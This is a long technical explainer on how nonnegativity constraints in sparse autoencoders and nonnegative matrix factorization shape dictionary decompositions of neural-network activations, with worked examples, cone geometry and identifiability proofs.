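# How nonnegativity constraints distort dictionary decompositions of model activations

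## What is a nonnegative dictionary decomposition, and why is it used?

A dictionary decomposition rebuilds a vector as a weighted sum of vectors from a fixed list, called the dictionary. Each vector in the dictionary is an atom, and the weights together are the code. A decomposition is nonnegative when every weight must be zero or positive, so atoms can be added but not subtracted. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use such decompositions to interpret the internal states of language and vision models. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a dictionary from data and produces codes that are mostly zeros.

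Researchers still use SAEs in 2026. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists SAEs and attribution graphs (maps of how internal features influence one another) among the company's methods for understanding what its models compute. It also notes that the output of these methods is complex and must itself be interpreted. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports work on a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE.

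### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. The entries of this vector are hard to interpret individually. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

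Many researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. The classic evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

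A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may need to represent many more concepts than that. If few of them occur at the same time, the model can still represent each one with its own direction, despite some overlap between directions. This is called superposition, and it means the dictionary should hold more atoms than the activation has entries. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on activations with 512 entries. But once atoms outnumber entries, many codes rebuild the same activation exactly, so selecting one requires a further criterion. Dictionary learning, the joint search for atoms and codes, uses sparsity, which means preferring codes with few nonzero entries.

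A two-dimensional example shows all of this. Let the atoms be a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), and let the activation be (3, 4), which equals both 3a + 4b and 5c. The second code is sparser by both usual measures. Its L0, the number of nonzero entries, is 1 rather than 2, and its L1, the sum of absolute values, is 5 rather than 7.

If the activation is instead (−3, −4), a signed code still needs only one atom, since the activation is −5c. A nonnegative code cannot represent it because no atom has a negative coordinate, so its best approximation sets every weight to zero. The sparsity requirement is the same for both codes, so the difference comes only from the sign constraint. Adding a fourth atom at (−0.6, −0.8) would let the nonnegative code represent the activation exactly, but the dictionary would then have two atoms for the same line.

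### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, the standard SAE takes an activation x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned bias b_pre from the activation, multiplies by a matrix with one row per latent (a latent is one unit of the SAE), adds a second bias, and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result z is the code. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each entry of z by the matching column of W_dec, which is that latent's atom, and adds the bias back. Training adjusts all the matrices and biases to minimise

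‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the L1 of the code, and λ sets the exchange rate between them.

Two popular variants change the nonlinearity. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it reaches a threshold and outputs zero otherwise. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and zeroes the rest. This sets L0 directly, so Gao and colleagues drop the L1 term, which they see as an advantage because L1 shrinks every positive entry of the code towards zero.

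Older forms of dictionary learning have no encoder and solve a new optimisation problem for each data point. Bricken and colleagues tried several and settled on the SAE because it scales to very large datasets (theirs had 8 billion activations). It also resembles the model's own layers, so it is less likely to extract structure that the model could not use.

### Sparsity and sign are separate choices

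It is easy to take the ReLU for a part of the sparsity machinery. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, pull the two apart by deriving the encoder from the older optimisation problem. For a fixed dictionary D and bias b, sparse coding looks for the z that minimises

½‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z)

where R is some penalty that rewards sparsity. A standard solver, the proximal gradient method, alternates a step downhill on the squared error with a correction for the penalty. That correction is the proximal operator of the penalty, which takes a vector u and returns the v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v): a point close to u that also scores well on R. Start the solver at z = 0, take one step of size 1, and the outcome is the proximal operator applied to Dᵀ(x − b). Replace Dᵀ and the constant by a freely learned matrix and bias, and this is an SAE encoder. The nonlinearity is the proximal operator,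 and each choice of R gives a different one.

Their Lemma 1 works out three cases. In each, R is a sparsity term plus a penalty that is zero when z ≥ 0 and infinite otherwise.

- **L1 plus the rule gives a shifted ReLU.** Each entry is a separate problem: minimise ½(z − u)² + λz over z ≥ 0. The slope vanishes at z = u − λ. If that is negative, the best permitted value is 0, so the answer is max(u − λ, 0).
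- **L0 plus the rule gives JumpReLU.** A nonzero entry now costs a flat λ whatever its size. For positive u only two candidates matter: z = 0, with cost ½u², and z = u, with cost λ. The second wins once u reaches √(2λ), which is the threshold. For negative u the answer is 0.
- **A cap of k nonzero entries plus the rule gives TopK.** Keeping a positive entry saves ½u² of error, while a negative entry can only become zero and saves nothing, so the best code keeps the k largest positive entries.

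Delete z ≥ 0 from each penalty and the same derivation yields a signed counterpart. Take u = (3, 0.4, −2), with λ = 0.5 and k = 2:

| Sparsity term | With z ≥ 0 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | shifted ReLU: (2.5, 0, 0) | soft thresholding: (2.5, 0, −1.5) |
| L0 | JumpReLU: (3, 0, 0) | hard thresholding: (3, 0, −2) |
| at most k nonzero | TopK: (3, 0.4, 0) | AbsTopK: (3, 0, −2) |

The nonnegativity constraint sets the strong −2 to zero in every row, and in the last row the free slot goes to the weaker 0.4. A trained SAE can compensate, for instance with another latent that responds positively to the same input, so the table describes the functions, not the dictionaries that training with them would produce. Zhu and colleagues build an SAE on the signed function in the last row.

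As λ goes to zero, the sparsity term vanishes and the shifted ReLU becomes the plain ReLU, which enforces only nonnegativity. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same result from geometry, describing ReLU as the projection onto the set of vectors with no negative entries. In an ordinary ReLU SAE, the pressure towards sparsity therefore comes from the L1 term in the loss and from the learned biases, although the ReLU turns small or negative values into exact zeros. For TopK, Gao and colleagues add a ReLU in their code to guarantee nonnegative values, but the training curves look the same without it because the k largest values are almost always positive. In practice, TopK excludes negative values because it ranks by value rather than by magnitude.

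One cannot expect to get the nonnegative solution by training a signed dictionary and discarding the negative weights, because the nonnegativity constraint changes the atoms themselves. *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (2021) makes this point about images, where the constraint forces the search towards atoms that combine without inverting contrast.

### Where the rule came from

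Sparse coding originally had no nonnegativity constraint. It typically penalized the absolute value of each code entry, so −2 and 2 received the same penalty. When applied to photographs, the method produced atoms much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex. But in *Non-negative sparse coding*, Hoyer objected that its features can cancel one another by subtraction, which conflicts with the usual idea of combining parts to form a whole.

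Hoyer took this complaint from Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung, who argued for nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) in 1999. NMF approximates a data matrix by the product of a dictionary and a matrix of codes, with no negative entries in either. Hoyer recounts that on pictures of faces, NMF found lips, noses and eyes, while principal component analysis, which allows either sign, found patterns that covered the whole face. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) presents NMF with a sparsity penalty as a version of the ordinary dictionary learning problem that differs only in its sign constraints on the atoms and codes.

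A small test by Hoyer suggests that nonnegativity alone is not enough to produce parts. He made 3 × 3 pixel images by adding up ten known atoms, six single bars and four double bars. Nonnegative sparse coding, his method combining nonnegativity with a sparsity penalty, recovered all ten. NMF alone recovered the six single bars when given six atoms, but missed some of them when given ten. Because a double bar is the sum of two single bars, the six single-bar atoms can already reconstruct every image perfectly. A separate double-bar atom is useful only if there is a penalty on the number or size of the weights. *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* later also attributed the appeal of NMF to sparseness, and noted that the method does not always produce enough of it.

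The nonnegativity constraint entered language research through work on word vectors. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) computes both signed and nonnegative sparse codes, and rounds the nonnegative ones to zeros and ones. It cites earlier work for the claim that nonnegativity is associated with interpretability, but its test with human judges used the signed codes. Judges saw four words from the top of one dimension and an intruder from its lower half. They identified the intruder 71% of the time, compared with 57% for the original dense vectors. This is evidence that sparsity helps interpretability, but not that nonnegativity does. Because the four coherent words always came from the top of a dimension, the test also could not have detected a meaningful negative end.

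*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi et al., 2017) gave the most explicit argument for nonnegative codes. In psychological studies, people asked to describe a thing list a few properties it has. Someone describing Pittsburgh may mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but is unlikely to mention that it lacks the Statue of Liberty. For this reason, *SPINE* trained an autoencoder with a ReLU capped at 1 on word vectors. It rejected the sigmoid, which is also nonnegative, because the sigmoid never reaches exactly zero.

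The argument works well for bridges but is weaker for properties with two real sides, because "cold" is more than the absence of "hot". In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found a "female" atom whose weight is high for female words and zero for male ones. A word with no gender might also get a zero, so this weight alone does not distinguish male words from genderless ones. The same team did use subtraction when they edited vectors by hand. Subtracting four units of a "military" atom from "soldier" gave a vector whose nearest neighbour was "man".

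Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, extended the method to the activations of BERT, an early transformer language model. Their example from word vectors shows the additive style clearly. The vector for "apple" is a sum in which an atom for mobile technology has a weight of 0.22, one for fruit 0.16, one for living organisms 0.11 and one for desserts 0.09, with lesser atoms grouped together at 0.42.

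One of their atoms for BERT responds to "left" in the sense of departing. A simple classifier using only this atom's weight at layer 4 distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, about the same as the 96.3% of a BERT model fine-tuned for such labelling. A nonnegative weight works very well for a property that a word either has or lacks.

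By 2023 nonnegativity had become part of the standard setup. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and Bricken and colleagues both used ReLU encoders. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) included nonnegative coefficients in its definition of the linear representation hypothesis. Zhu and colleagues state the hypothesis without this restriction, and point out that the sign of a two-way concept's coefficient carries meaning, such as whether the fitting word for a monarch is "king" or "queen". The two groups therefore disagree about whether a concept's coefficient can be negative, and choosing an activation function means adopting one of these views before training starts.

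### Nonnegative activations and signed ones

Hoyer also had a biological reason for requiring nonnegativity, since a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero. He assumed that the data were nonnegative too, as pixel brightness is. Some model activations are also nonnegative. For example, Bricken and colleagues decomposed the outputs of a ReLU layer, which are never negative. That layer is inside the model's MLP, the block of a transformer that processes each token's vector separately.

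Most later work concerns the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to, whose entries can be positive or negative. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each vector's entries during preprocessing, so any resulting vector that isn't all zeros must have some negative entries. Atoms for such data need negative entries too. The SAE therefore requires only the codes to be nonnegative, an arrangement known as semi-NMF. Bricken and colleagues also let atoms point in any direction and subtract a bias first, even though their data are nonnegative.

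Signed atoms undercut the argument from parts, because they let features cancel even when every weight is positive. For example, 5 × (0.6, 0.8) plus 5 × (0.6, −0.8) is (6, 0), so the second coordinates cancel. This could not happen with Lee and Seung's faces, because both factors were nonnegative. The argument from presence and absence still applies to the residual stream, because it depends on the concept and not on the data.

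### Identifiability

A decomposition can reconstruct the data perfectly and still have the wrong atoms. Suppose that underlying variables, called sources, generated the data, so that X = AS, where S contains the sources' values and A contains their directions. For any invertible matrix R, X also equals (AR)(R⁻¹S), so the data alone give no reason to prefer A to the mixed directions AR. The true factors are identifiable if they are the only solution, up to reordering and rescaling. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) describes an identifiability result as a statement of the conditions the data must meet for an algorithm to extract the true sources in principle.

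Nonnegativity excludes every R that would put a negative number into the codes, and sparsity excludes those that would make too many zeros nonzero. Neither constraint is certain to leave only one candidate. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether SAE dictionaries allow unique codes, and doubts that an encoder as simple as an SAE's can find the solutions for which theory offers guarantees.

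*Complete or Sparse* (2026) treats the two constraints as separate ways to recover the true sources and tests the first in a network with as many units as sources. The experiment compared encoders that differed only in the last step, which was either linear or a ReLU. When the last step was a ReLU and the sources were sparse and nonnegative, training slowly produced one unit per source. The sources stayed mixed when the encoder was linear or when they were spread over a sphere.

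## What can nonnegative combinations represent?

Take a few vectors and add them together in every possible combination of nonnegative amounts. Mathematicians call the set of results the conic hull of those vectors, or simply their cone. For atoms d₁ to d_m it is

cone(d₁, …, d_m) = { α₁d₁ + … + α_m d_m : every α ≥ 0 }

One atom generates a ray, a half-line starting at the origin. Two perpendicular atoms in the plane generate a quarter of the plane, while their linear span, which also allows negative coefficients, is the whole plane.

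An SAE's decoder adds a bias to a nonnegative combination of atoms, so the reconstructions lie in the atoms' cone, shifted to put its tip at the decoder bias. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) defines its "concept cone" without the bias, which puts the tip at the origin.

Sparsity shrinks the set further. If a code can have at most k nonzero entries, the SAE can reach only nonnegative combinations of at most k atoms. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this set a sparse nonnegative span. When k = 1, it is a set of separate rays.

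### How many atoms fill a space

With signed codes, n atoms are enough to reach every point of an n-dimensional space. Nonnegative codes need at least n + 1. To see why, suppose that the atoms v₁ to v_m reach every point. Then they also reach −v_m, so −v_m = α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m for some nonnegative amounts. Moving the last term across gives

−(1 + α_m)v_m = α₁v₁ + … + α_{m−1}v_{m−1}

so v_m lies in the linear span of the other atoms. Those others must then span the space without it, which takes at least n of them.

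Hare and Song (2015), in *On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets*, call a set of vectors a positive basis if its nonnegative combinations fill the whole space and no member is a nonnegative combination of the rest. Chandler Davis proved in 1954 that a positive basis of n-dimensional space has at most 2n members. *Simplicial and Conical Decomposition of Positively Spanning Sets* (2020) calls the smallest kind, with n + 1 members, a simplex and the largest, with 2n, a cross. In three dimensions, four atoms pointing to the corners of a tetrahedron form a simplex, and six atoms pointing both ways along three axes form a cross. The largest positive bases consist of pairs of vectors pointing in opposite directions, a result that *Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression* (2026) credits to Davis and to McKinney (1962).

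Nonnegative combinations of 513 well-chosen atoms can represent every vector with 512 entries. If a dictionary can represent all of these vectors and has more than 1,024 atoms, some atoms can be removed and the rest will still represent every vector. Bricken and colleagues use far wider dictionaries, which can be justified by the need for sparse codes but not by the need to represent every vector.

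The ceiling of 2n applies only to sets whose nonnegative combinations fill the space. Hare and Song place any number of atoms (x, y, 1) on a circle at height 1, and none of them is a nonnegative combination of the others. Every atom has third coordinate 1, so the weights in such a combination would have to add up to 1, and a weighted average of different points on a circle lies strictly inside the circle. A thousand of these atoms are therefore all needed to generate their cone, although three would be enough with signed codes. Adding one atom that points straight down makes 997 of the thousand redundant, because the new atom and three evenly spaced atoms from the circle already fill the whole space.

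### Three atoms or four in the plane

The choice between a simplex and a cross affects what each latent appears to mean. For example, two-dimensional activations might have two signed sources. Temperature runs from cold on the left to hot on the right, and size runs from small at the bottom to large at the top. The cross dictionary has two antipodal pairs of atoms, one along each axis. The simplex dictionary has three atoms at 120° to one another: u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

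| Input | Activation | Code with two antipodal pairs | Code with u₁, u₂, u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (1, 0) | one latent at 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| cold | (−1, 0) | one latent at 1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| large | (0, 1) | one latent at 1 | (0.58, 1.15, 0) |
| small | (0, −1) | one latent at 1 | (0.58, 0, 1.15) |

The antipodal pairs give each pole its own latent. With three atoms, u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 0, so the opposite of u₁ is u₂ + u₃, and "cold" appears as two latents active together. Someone labelling latents one at a time from these four inputs would call u₂ "large" and u₃ "small", since the large and small inputs activate them most strongly. No latent would be labelled "cold". The latent for u₁ would be labelled "hot", although it is also active on inputs that are large or small but not hot.

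*The geometry and classification of positive frames* (2026) explains that every positive basis has a relation of this kind, in which strictly positive amounts of its members add up to zero. Adding a multiple of that relation to a code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Here, the codes (1, 0, 0) and (4, 3, 3) reconstruct the same point. The table lists the codes with the fewest nonzero entries.

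The nonnegativity constraint permits both dictionaries. Sparsity favours the antipodal pairs if inputs usually involve one source at a time, because three of the four single-source inputs need two latents under the three-atom dictionary. If both sources are nearly always away from neutral, both dictionaries use two latents per input, so the L0 advantage disappears, but L1 still differs. Averaged over all directions in the plane, the L1 norm of the latents for an activation of length 1 is about 1.27 with the pairs and 1.65 with the three atoms.

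Similar cancellation occurs in trained SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies language models in which a few extremely large values dominate the activations. In the middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component. One atom aligned with that direction could reconstruct it, but so could two unit-length atoms on opposite sides of it, each at an angle θ, because their perpendicular components cancel. To reconstruct one unit along the direction, each of the two atoms needs a weight of 1/(2 cos θ), for a total L1 of 1/cos θ. At 60° the total is 2, just as for "cold" above. TopK doesn't penalize large weights, so every angle below 90° gives a perfect reconstruction as long as both atoms can be active at once.

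Delisle and Tan's SAEs used partly aligned atoms, and different ones in each training run. In five of the models, only about 5% to 11% of the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model most had a close match in another run. To measure cancellation, Delisle and Tan added up the squared size of each atom's contribution perpendicular to the dominant direction, then divided by the squared size of the contributions' sum. Random sets of latents scored about 1, while the latents that rebuilt the dominant direction scored from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of matching latents from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 barely changed, from 64.0 to 63.5.

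What was missing was therefore a penalty on size. These results do not show that the sign constraint caused the instability, because signed codes could combine partly aligned atoms in the same way and all the SAE types in the comparison had nonnegative codes.

### One extra atom is enough

The three-atom dictionary is a case of a general construction in Gillis and Kumar (2014), *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They start with any k atoms that reconstruct a data set exactly with signed codes, then add the atom −(a₁ + … + a_k). The k + 1 atoms sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every entry of a code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For each data point, they add just enough to bring the most negative entry to zero. For example, with two original atoms, the code (2, −3) becomes (2, −3, 0) when the new atom is included, and adding 3 to each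 entry gives (5, 0, 3). The reconstruction is the same, since 5a₁ + 3(−a₁ − a₂) = 2a₁ − 3a₂.

The rank of a data matrix is the number of independent directions its points span, and the smallest exact factorization with signed codes has that many atoms. Gillis and Kumar define the semi-nonnegative rank as the number of atoms in the smallest exact semi-NMF, and show by construction that it equals either the rank or the rank plus one. For approximations, the best semi-NMF with r atoms has an error no larger than that of the best signed factorization with r − 1 atoms.

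Requiring nonnegative codes restricts very little by itself if the atoms can have entries of either sign. The construction works for any set of atoms that spans the data, including arbitrary mixtures of the true source directions. Identifying the true directions therefore requires further conditions on the codes.

The construction adds only one atom, but it can make codes much less sparse. Take 512 atoms and a signed code whose only nonzero entry is −1. The construction changes that entry to 0 and sets the other 511 entries and the new atom's entry to 1, so L0 rises from 1 to 512. Gillis and Kumar also describe sign splitting, which adds the opposite of every atom. This keeps L0 at 1 but doubles the dictionary to 1,024 atoms. Nonnegativity alone therefore requires at most one extra atom, but keeping the codes as sparse as their signed versions can require one for every signed source.

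### Where the tip of the cone sits

Gillis and Kumar also determine when the extra atom is unnecessary. This happens exactly when all nonzero data points lie strictly on one side of some flat boundary through the origin. Data centred on their mean never meet this condition, unless they are all zero. If x₁ + … + x_N = 0, then

−x_j = the sum of all the other points,

so the cone of the data contains the opposite of every data point. A cone that contains both x_j and −x_j for every j contains every signed combination of them, which is their whole linear span.

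For example, the points (4, 1), (1, 4) and (1, 1) lie in a wedge that two atoms generate, one along (4, 1) and one along (1, 4). Their mean is (2, 2), and subtracting it gives (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1). These points surround the origin, so no wedge holds them, and a nonnegative dictionary needs three atoms. The data have the same shape as before, but the origin has moved. (Centring here means subtracting the average data point, unlike the preprocessing of Gao and colleagues, which works within each vector.)

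In an SAE, the decoder bias plays the part of the origin. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses an idealized SAE objective with nonnegative codes and a free bias b. Whatever the atoms and codes, the b that minimizes squared error makes the average reconstruction equal the average activation:

mean(x) = b + mean(z₁)d₁ + … + mean(z_m)d_m

If this b is the data mean, the weighted atoms must add up to zero, with a positive weight for every latent that is ever active. By the same argument as for centred data, the cone of those atoms is their entire linear span, so it has no edges and we can learn nothing about the data from its shape. A bias away from the mean allows a proper cone but does not guarantee one.

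A bias can also make a signed source nonnegative without splitting it. Let s range from −1 to 1 and let x = sv + c, where v is the source's direction and c a constant. Then

x = (s + 1)v + (c − v)

so a single latent with code s + 1 and bias c − v represents the source exactly. The same shift works for several bounded sources at once. It does not work for a source with no lower limit, and a single extreme value in the data forces a larger shift for every input.

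The shifted code is no longer zero at the neutral point. Suppose s is 0 (neutral) on 90% of tokens and takes the values −1 and 1 on 5% each. The shifted latent is then active on 95% of tokens, with an average value of 1, and is zero only when s is −1. Anyone who takes zero to mean "absent" and positive values to mean "present" would misinterpret nearly every token. An antipodal pair is active on only 10% of tokens, with an average total of 0.1. *Convex Efficient Coding* shows that which arrangement is more efficient depends on how sparse the source is.

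### Concepts described as cones

Since 2025, several groups have used cones to describe individual concepts rather than whole dictionaries. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for sets of perpendicular directions whose nonnegative combinations all control whether a model refuses a request. It reports cones of up to five dimensions in all the models it tests. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) apply the method to true and false statements. They train each direction so that adding it makes a model answer "Yes" to false statements and removing it makes the model answer "No" to true ones. They then draw 64 random nonnegative combinations and measure how often removing one turns a truthful answer into an untruthful one.

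With five dimensions, the rate was 100% for Qwen2.5-7B and 97.3% for Gemma-2-9B, but only 27.1% for Gemma-2-2B. The larger models therefore have several directions that affect truthful answers. The test is weaker evidence on whether the region is a cone, because removing a direction v subtracts the activation's component along v, which is the same operation for v and −v. The sampling also stays inside the cone, so it cannot show that combinations with a negative weight would fail. *Minionese* (2026) finds that refusal, by contrast, is effectively one-dimensional across languages.

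Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, fit a cone around data points instead of generating one from atoms. For each concept, they use the average direction of 50 examples as the axis, then record the widest angle from that axis and the range of vector lengths. The resulting region contained 94.3% of new examples on average, but it often contained almost as many other inputs. With equal numbers of examples and non-examples, a score of 0.5 means no separation, and visual concepts scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Concepts defined by particular words did better, at 0.79 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Because the method measures angles from the origin, moving the origin would change these cones too.

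*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a third construction, in which each attribute of a concept defines a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The concept is the region where all its half-spaces overlap, which is a cone. A ReLU latent is also active on a half-space, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, but the encoder's biases can move the boundary off the origin. The region where several latents are active together is therefore convex but not necessarily a cone.

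Rocchi and colleagues compare the cone of an SAE's atoms with labelled concept directions from concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers trained to predict human-named concepts as an intermediate step. Their coverage score is the share of these directions' squared length that nonnegative combinations of SAE atoms can reconstruct. On ImageNet, trained TopK SAEs scored between 0.01 and 0.17, while SAEs with random atoms scored between 0.87 and 0.91.

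Rocchi and colleagues attribute this to the wider spread of random atoms. The geometry supports their explanation, because a large number of random directions almost never all lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, and when they don't, their cone fills the space. Coverage of a trained SAE also depends heavily on its settings. With features from the vision model DINOv2, raising the share of active latents from 0.12% to 10% increased coverage from 0.01 to 0.92, while the accuracy with which the codes predicted the labelled concepts (R²) rose only from 0.77 to 0.80. On ImageNet, R² was 0.71 to 0.77 for trained SAEs and 0.20 to 0.32 for random ones. A concept's presence inside the cone is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned it.

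## When does nonnegative matrix factorization have only one answer?

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) writes the data as

X = WH, with W ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0

where each column of X is a data point, each column of W an atom and each column of H a code. There are r atoms, one per source. Assume that r is also the rank of X, so that no atom is a signed combination of the others. Any other exact factorization with r atoms then has the form

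X = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H)

for some invertible r × r matrix Q. NMF has more than one answer when some Q does more than reorder and rescale the atoms, yet still leaves both new factors without negative entries.

Such a Q is easy to find if one atom, w₁, is positive wherever another atom, w₂, is positive. Subtracting a small multiple of w₂ from w₁ then creates no negative entries, and a change in the codes makes up for it:

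w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ = (w₁ − εw₂)h₁ + w₂(h₂ + εh₁)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the rows of H that hold the amounts of the two sources in each data point. Gillis and Rajkó (2022) use this argument in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* to show that a unique factorization needs zeros in both factors. For any two atoms, each must be zero at some coordinate where the other is positive, and for any two sources, each must occur in some data point without the other. *Theorems on Positive Data* gives the same requirement under the name "boundary close". These zeros are also sufficient with two sources, but not with three or more.

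### Sources that occur alone

Codes are separable when every source occurs alone in at least one data point. The atoms generate a cone, and each atom lies on one of its extreme rays, the edges that no combination of other vectors in the cone can produce. A data point that contains a single source is a multiple of that source's atom, so it lies on the same edge. When the codes are separable, the data therefore generate the same cone as the atoms, and finding the atoms means picking out the data points on its edges.

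*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple way to do this when the entries of each code add up to 1. The algorithm selects the longest data point, which must be an atom because a weighted average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them. It then subtracts each data point's component along the selected point, and repeats both steps until it has r atoms. An early mistake affects the later selections.

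Separable codes do not make plain NMF unique, since a wider cone may still fit between the data and the region where all coordinates are nonnegative. Gillis and Rajkó note that the factorization is unique if W is separable as well, meaning that each atom has a coordinate where it alone is nonzero. Donoho and Stodden called this condition on the atoms separability in their 2003 paper *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* They considered images built from movable parts, and required that each part in each position have a pixel that no other part or position lights up, and that the images show every combination of positions.

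To test the idea, they drew 256 images of a stick figure whose four limbs each take one of four positions. Lee and Seung's NMF algorithm found all 16 limb positions, but several of those atoms also contained traces of the torso. The torso appears in every image, which violates the conditions that guarantee a unique factorization. Because each limb is always in exactly one of its positions, adding the torso to all four atoms of one limb reconstructs the images just as well as giving the torso its own atom.

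Separability is plausible in some fields. A satellite image may contain pixels that show only water, and a topic in a collection of news articles may have words that appear in no other topic. But *Iterative Geometric Structure Guided Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Scheme for Bulk Tissue RNA-seq*, a paper on gene expression, considers separability too strong to assume for both factors in practice, especially with noisy data.

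### The sufficiently scattered condition

Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami (2014), in *Non-Negative matrix factorization revisited*, found a weaker condition that still guarantees a unique answer. The codes need not reach the edges of the nonnegative region, provided that their cone contains a certain round cone:

C = { x : 1ᵀx ≥ √(r−1)·‖x‖ }

In this formula, 1ᵀx is the sum of the entries of x, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Since 1ᵀx equals √r·‖x‖ times the cosine of the angle between x and (1, …, 1), C is the cone of all vectors within a fixed angle of (1, …, 1). With three sources, that angle is 35.3°, while each coordinate axis is 54.7° from (1, 1, 1). C is the widest such cone that fits in the nonnegative region. It touches each face along one ray, where one source is absent and all the others are equal.

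The definition also has a boundary condition, which uses dual cones. The dual of a cone is the set of all vectors y whose inner product with every vector in the cone is zero or positive. Enlarging a cone shrinks its dual, because y has more inequalities to satisfy. The dual of C is

C* = { y : 1ᵀy ≥ ‖y‖ }

A code matrix H is sufficiently scattered if

1. the cone of its columns contains C, and
2. the only vectors in the dual of that cone with 1ᵀy = ‖y‖ are nonnegative multiples of the unit vectors (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on.

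The boundary condition excludes cases in which the cone of the codes only just contains C. Gillis and Luce (2024) point out in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* that several slightly different versions of the condition are in use.

Huang and colleagues proved that NMF has a unique answer if the columns of H and the rows of W are both sufficiently scattered. A short proof shows that any Q that leaves both factors nonnegative can only reorder and rescale. Let q₁, …, q_r be the columns of Q and p₁, …, p_r the rows of Q⁻¹.

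- WQ has no negative entries, so each q_j has a nonnegative inner product with every row of W. That puts q_j in the dual of a cone that contains C, and hence in C*, which gives ‖q_j‖ ≤ 1ᵀq_j. The same argument applied to Q⁻¹H gives ‖p_j‖ ≤ 1ᵀp_j.
- The determinant of a matrix is never larger in absolute value than the product of the lengths of its columns, or of its rows. Since the determinants of Q and Q⁻¹ multiply to 1, the product of all the numbers (1ᵀq_j)(1ᵀp_j) is at least 1.
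- These r numbers add up to 1ᵀQQ⁻¹1 = r, so their average is 1. Positive numbers with an average of 1 have a product of at most 1.
- The product is therefore exactly 1, and every inequality above is an equality. In particular 1ᵀq_j = ‖q_j‖, and by the boundary condition each q_j is a multiple of a unit vector.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, since some factorizations that fail it are still unique. *Convex Efficient Coding* says the same of earlier scattering results in general, and gives a condition, tight scattering, that is both necessary and sufficient for uniqueness in a form of semi-NMF. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) extends the approach from matrices to tensors, which are arrays with more than two indices.

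### Three sources that are never alone

Suppose there are three sources and six data points, whose codes are the six orderings of (1−t, t, 0) for some t between 0 and ½. Each data point contains a larger amount of one source and a smaller amount of another. The codes are separable only at t = 0.

All six codes lie in the triangle of nonnegative vectors whose entries add up to 1. The round cone C meets this triangle in its inscribed circle, which has radius 1/√6. The codes are the corners of the hexagon left after cutting off the triangle's three corners. The cut near the first corner is the line where the first entry equals 1−t, and its distance from the centre is (2/3 − t)·√(3/2). This distance is greater than the circle's radius exactly when t is below 1/3. The codes are therefore sufficiently scattered as long as the larger source is more than twice the smaller one, even though no source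 occurs alone.

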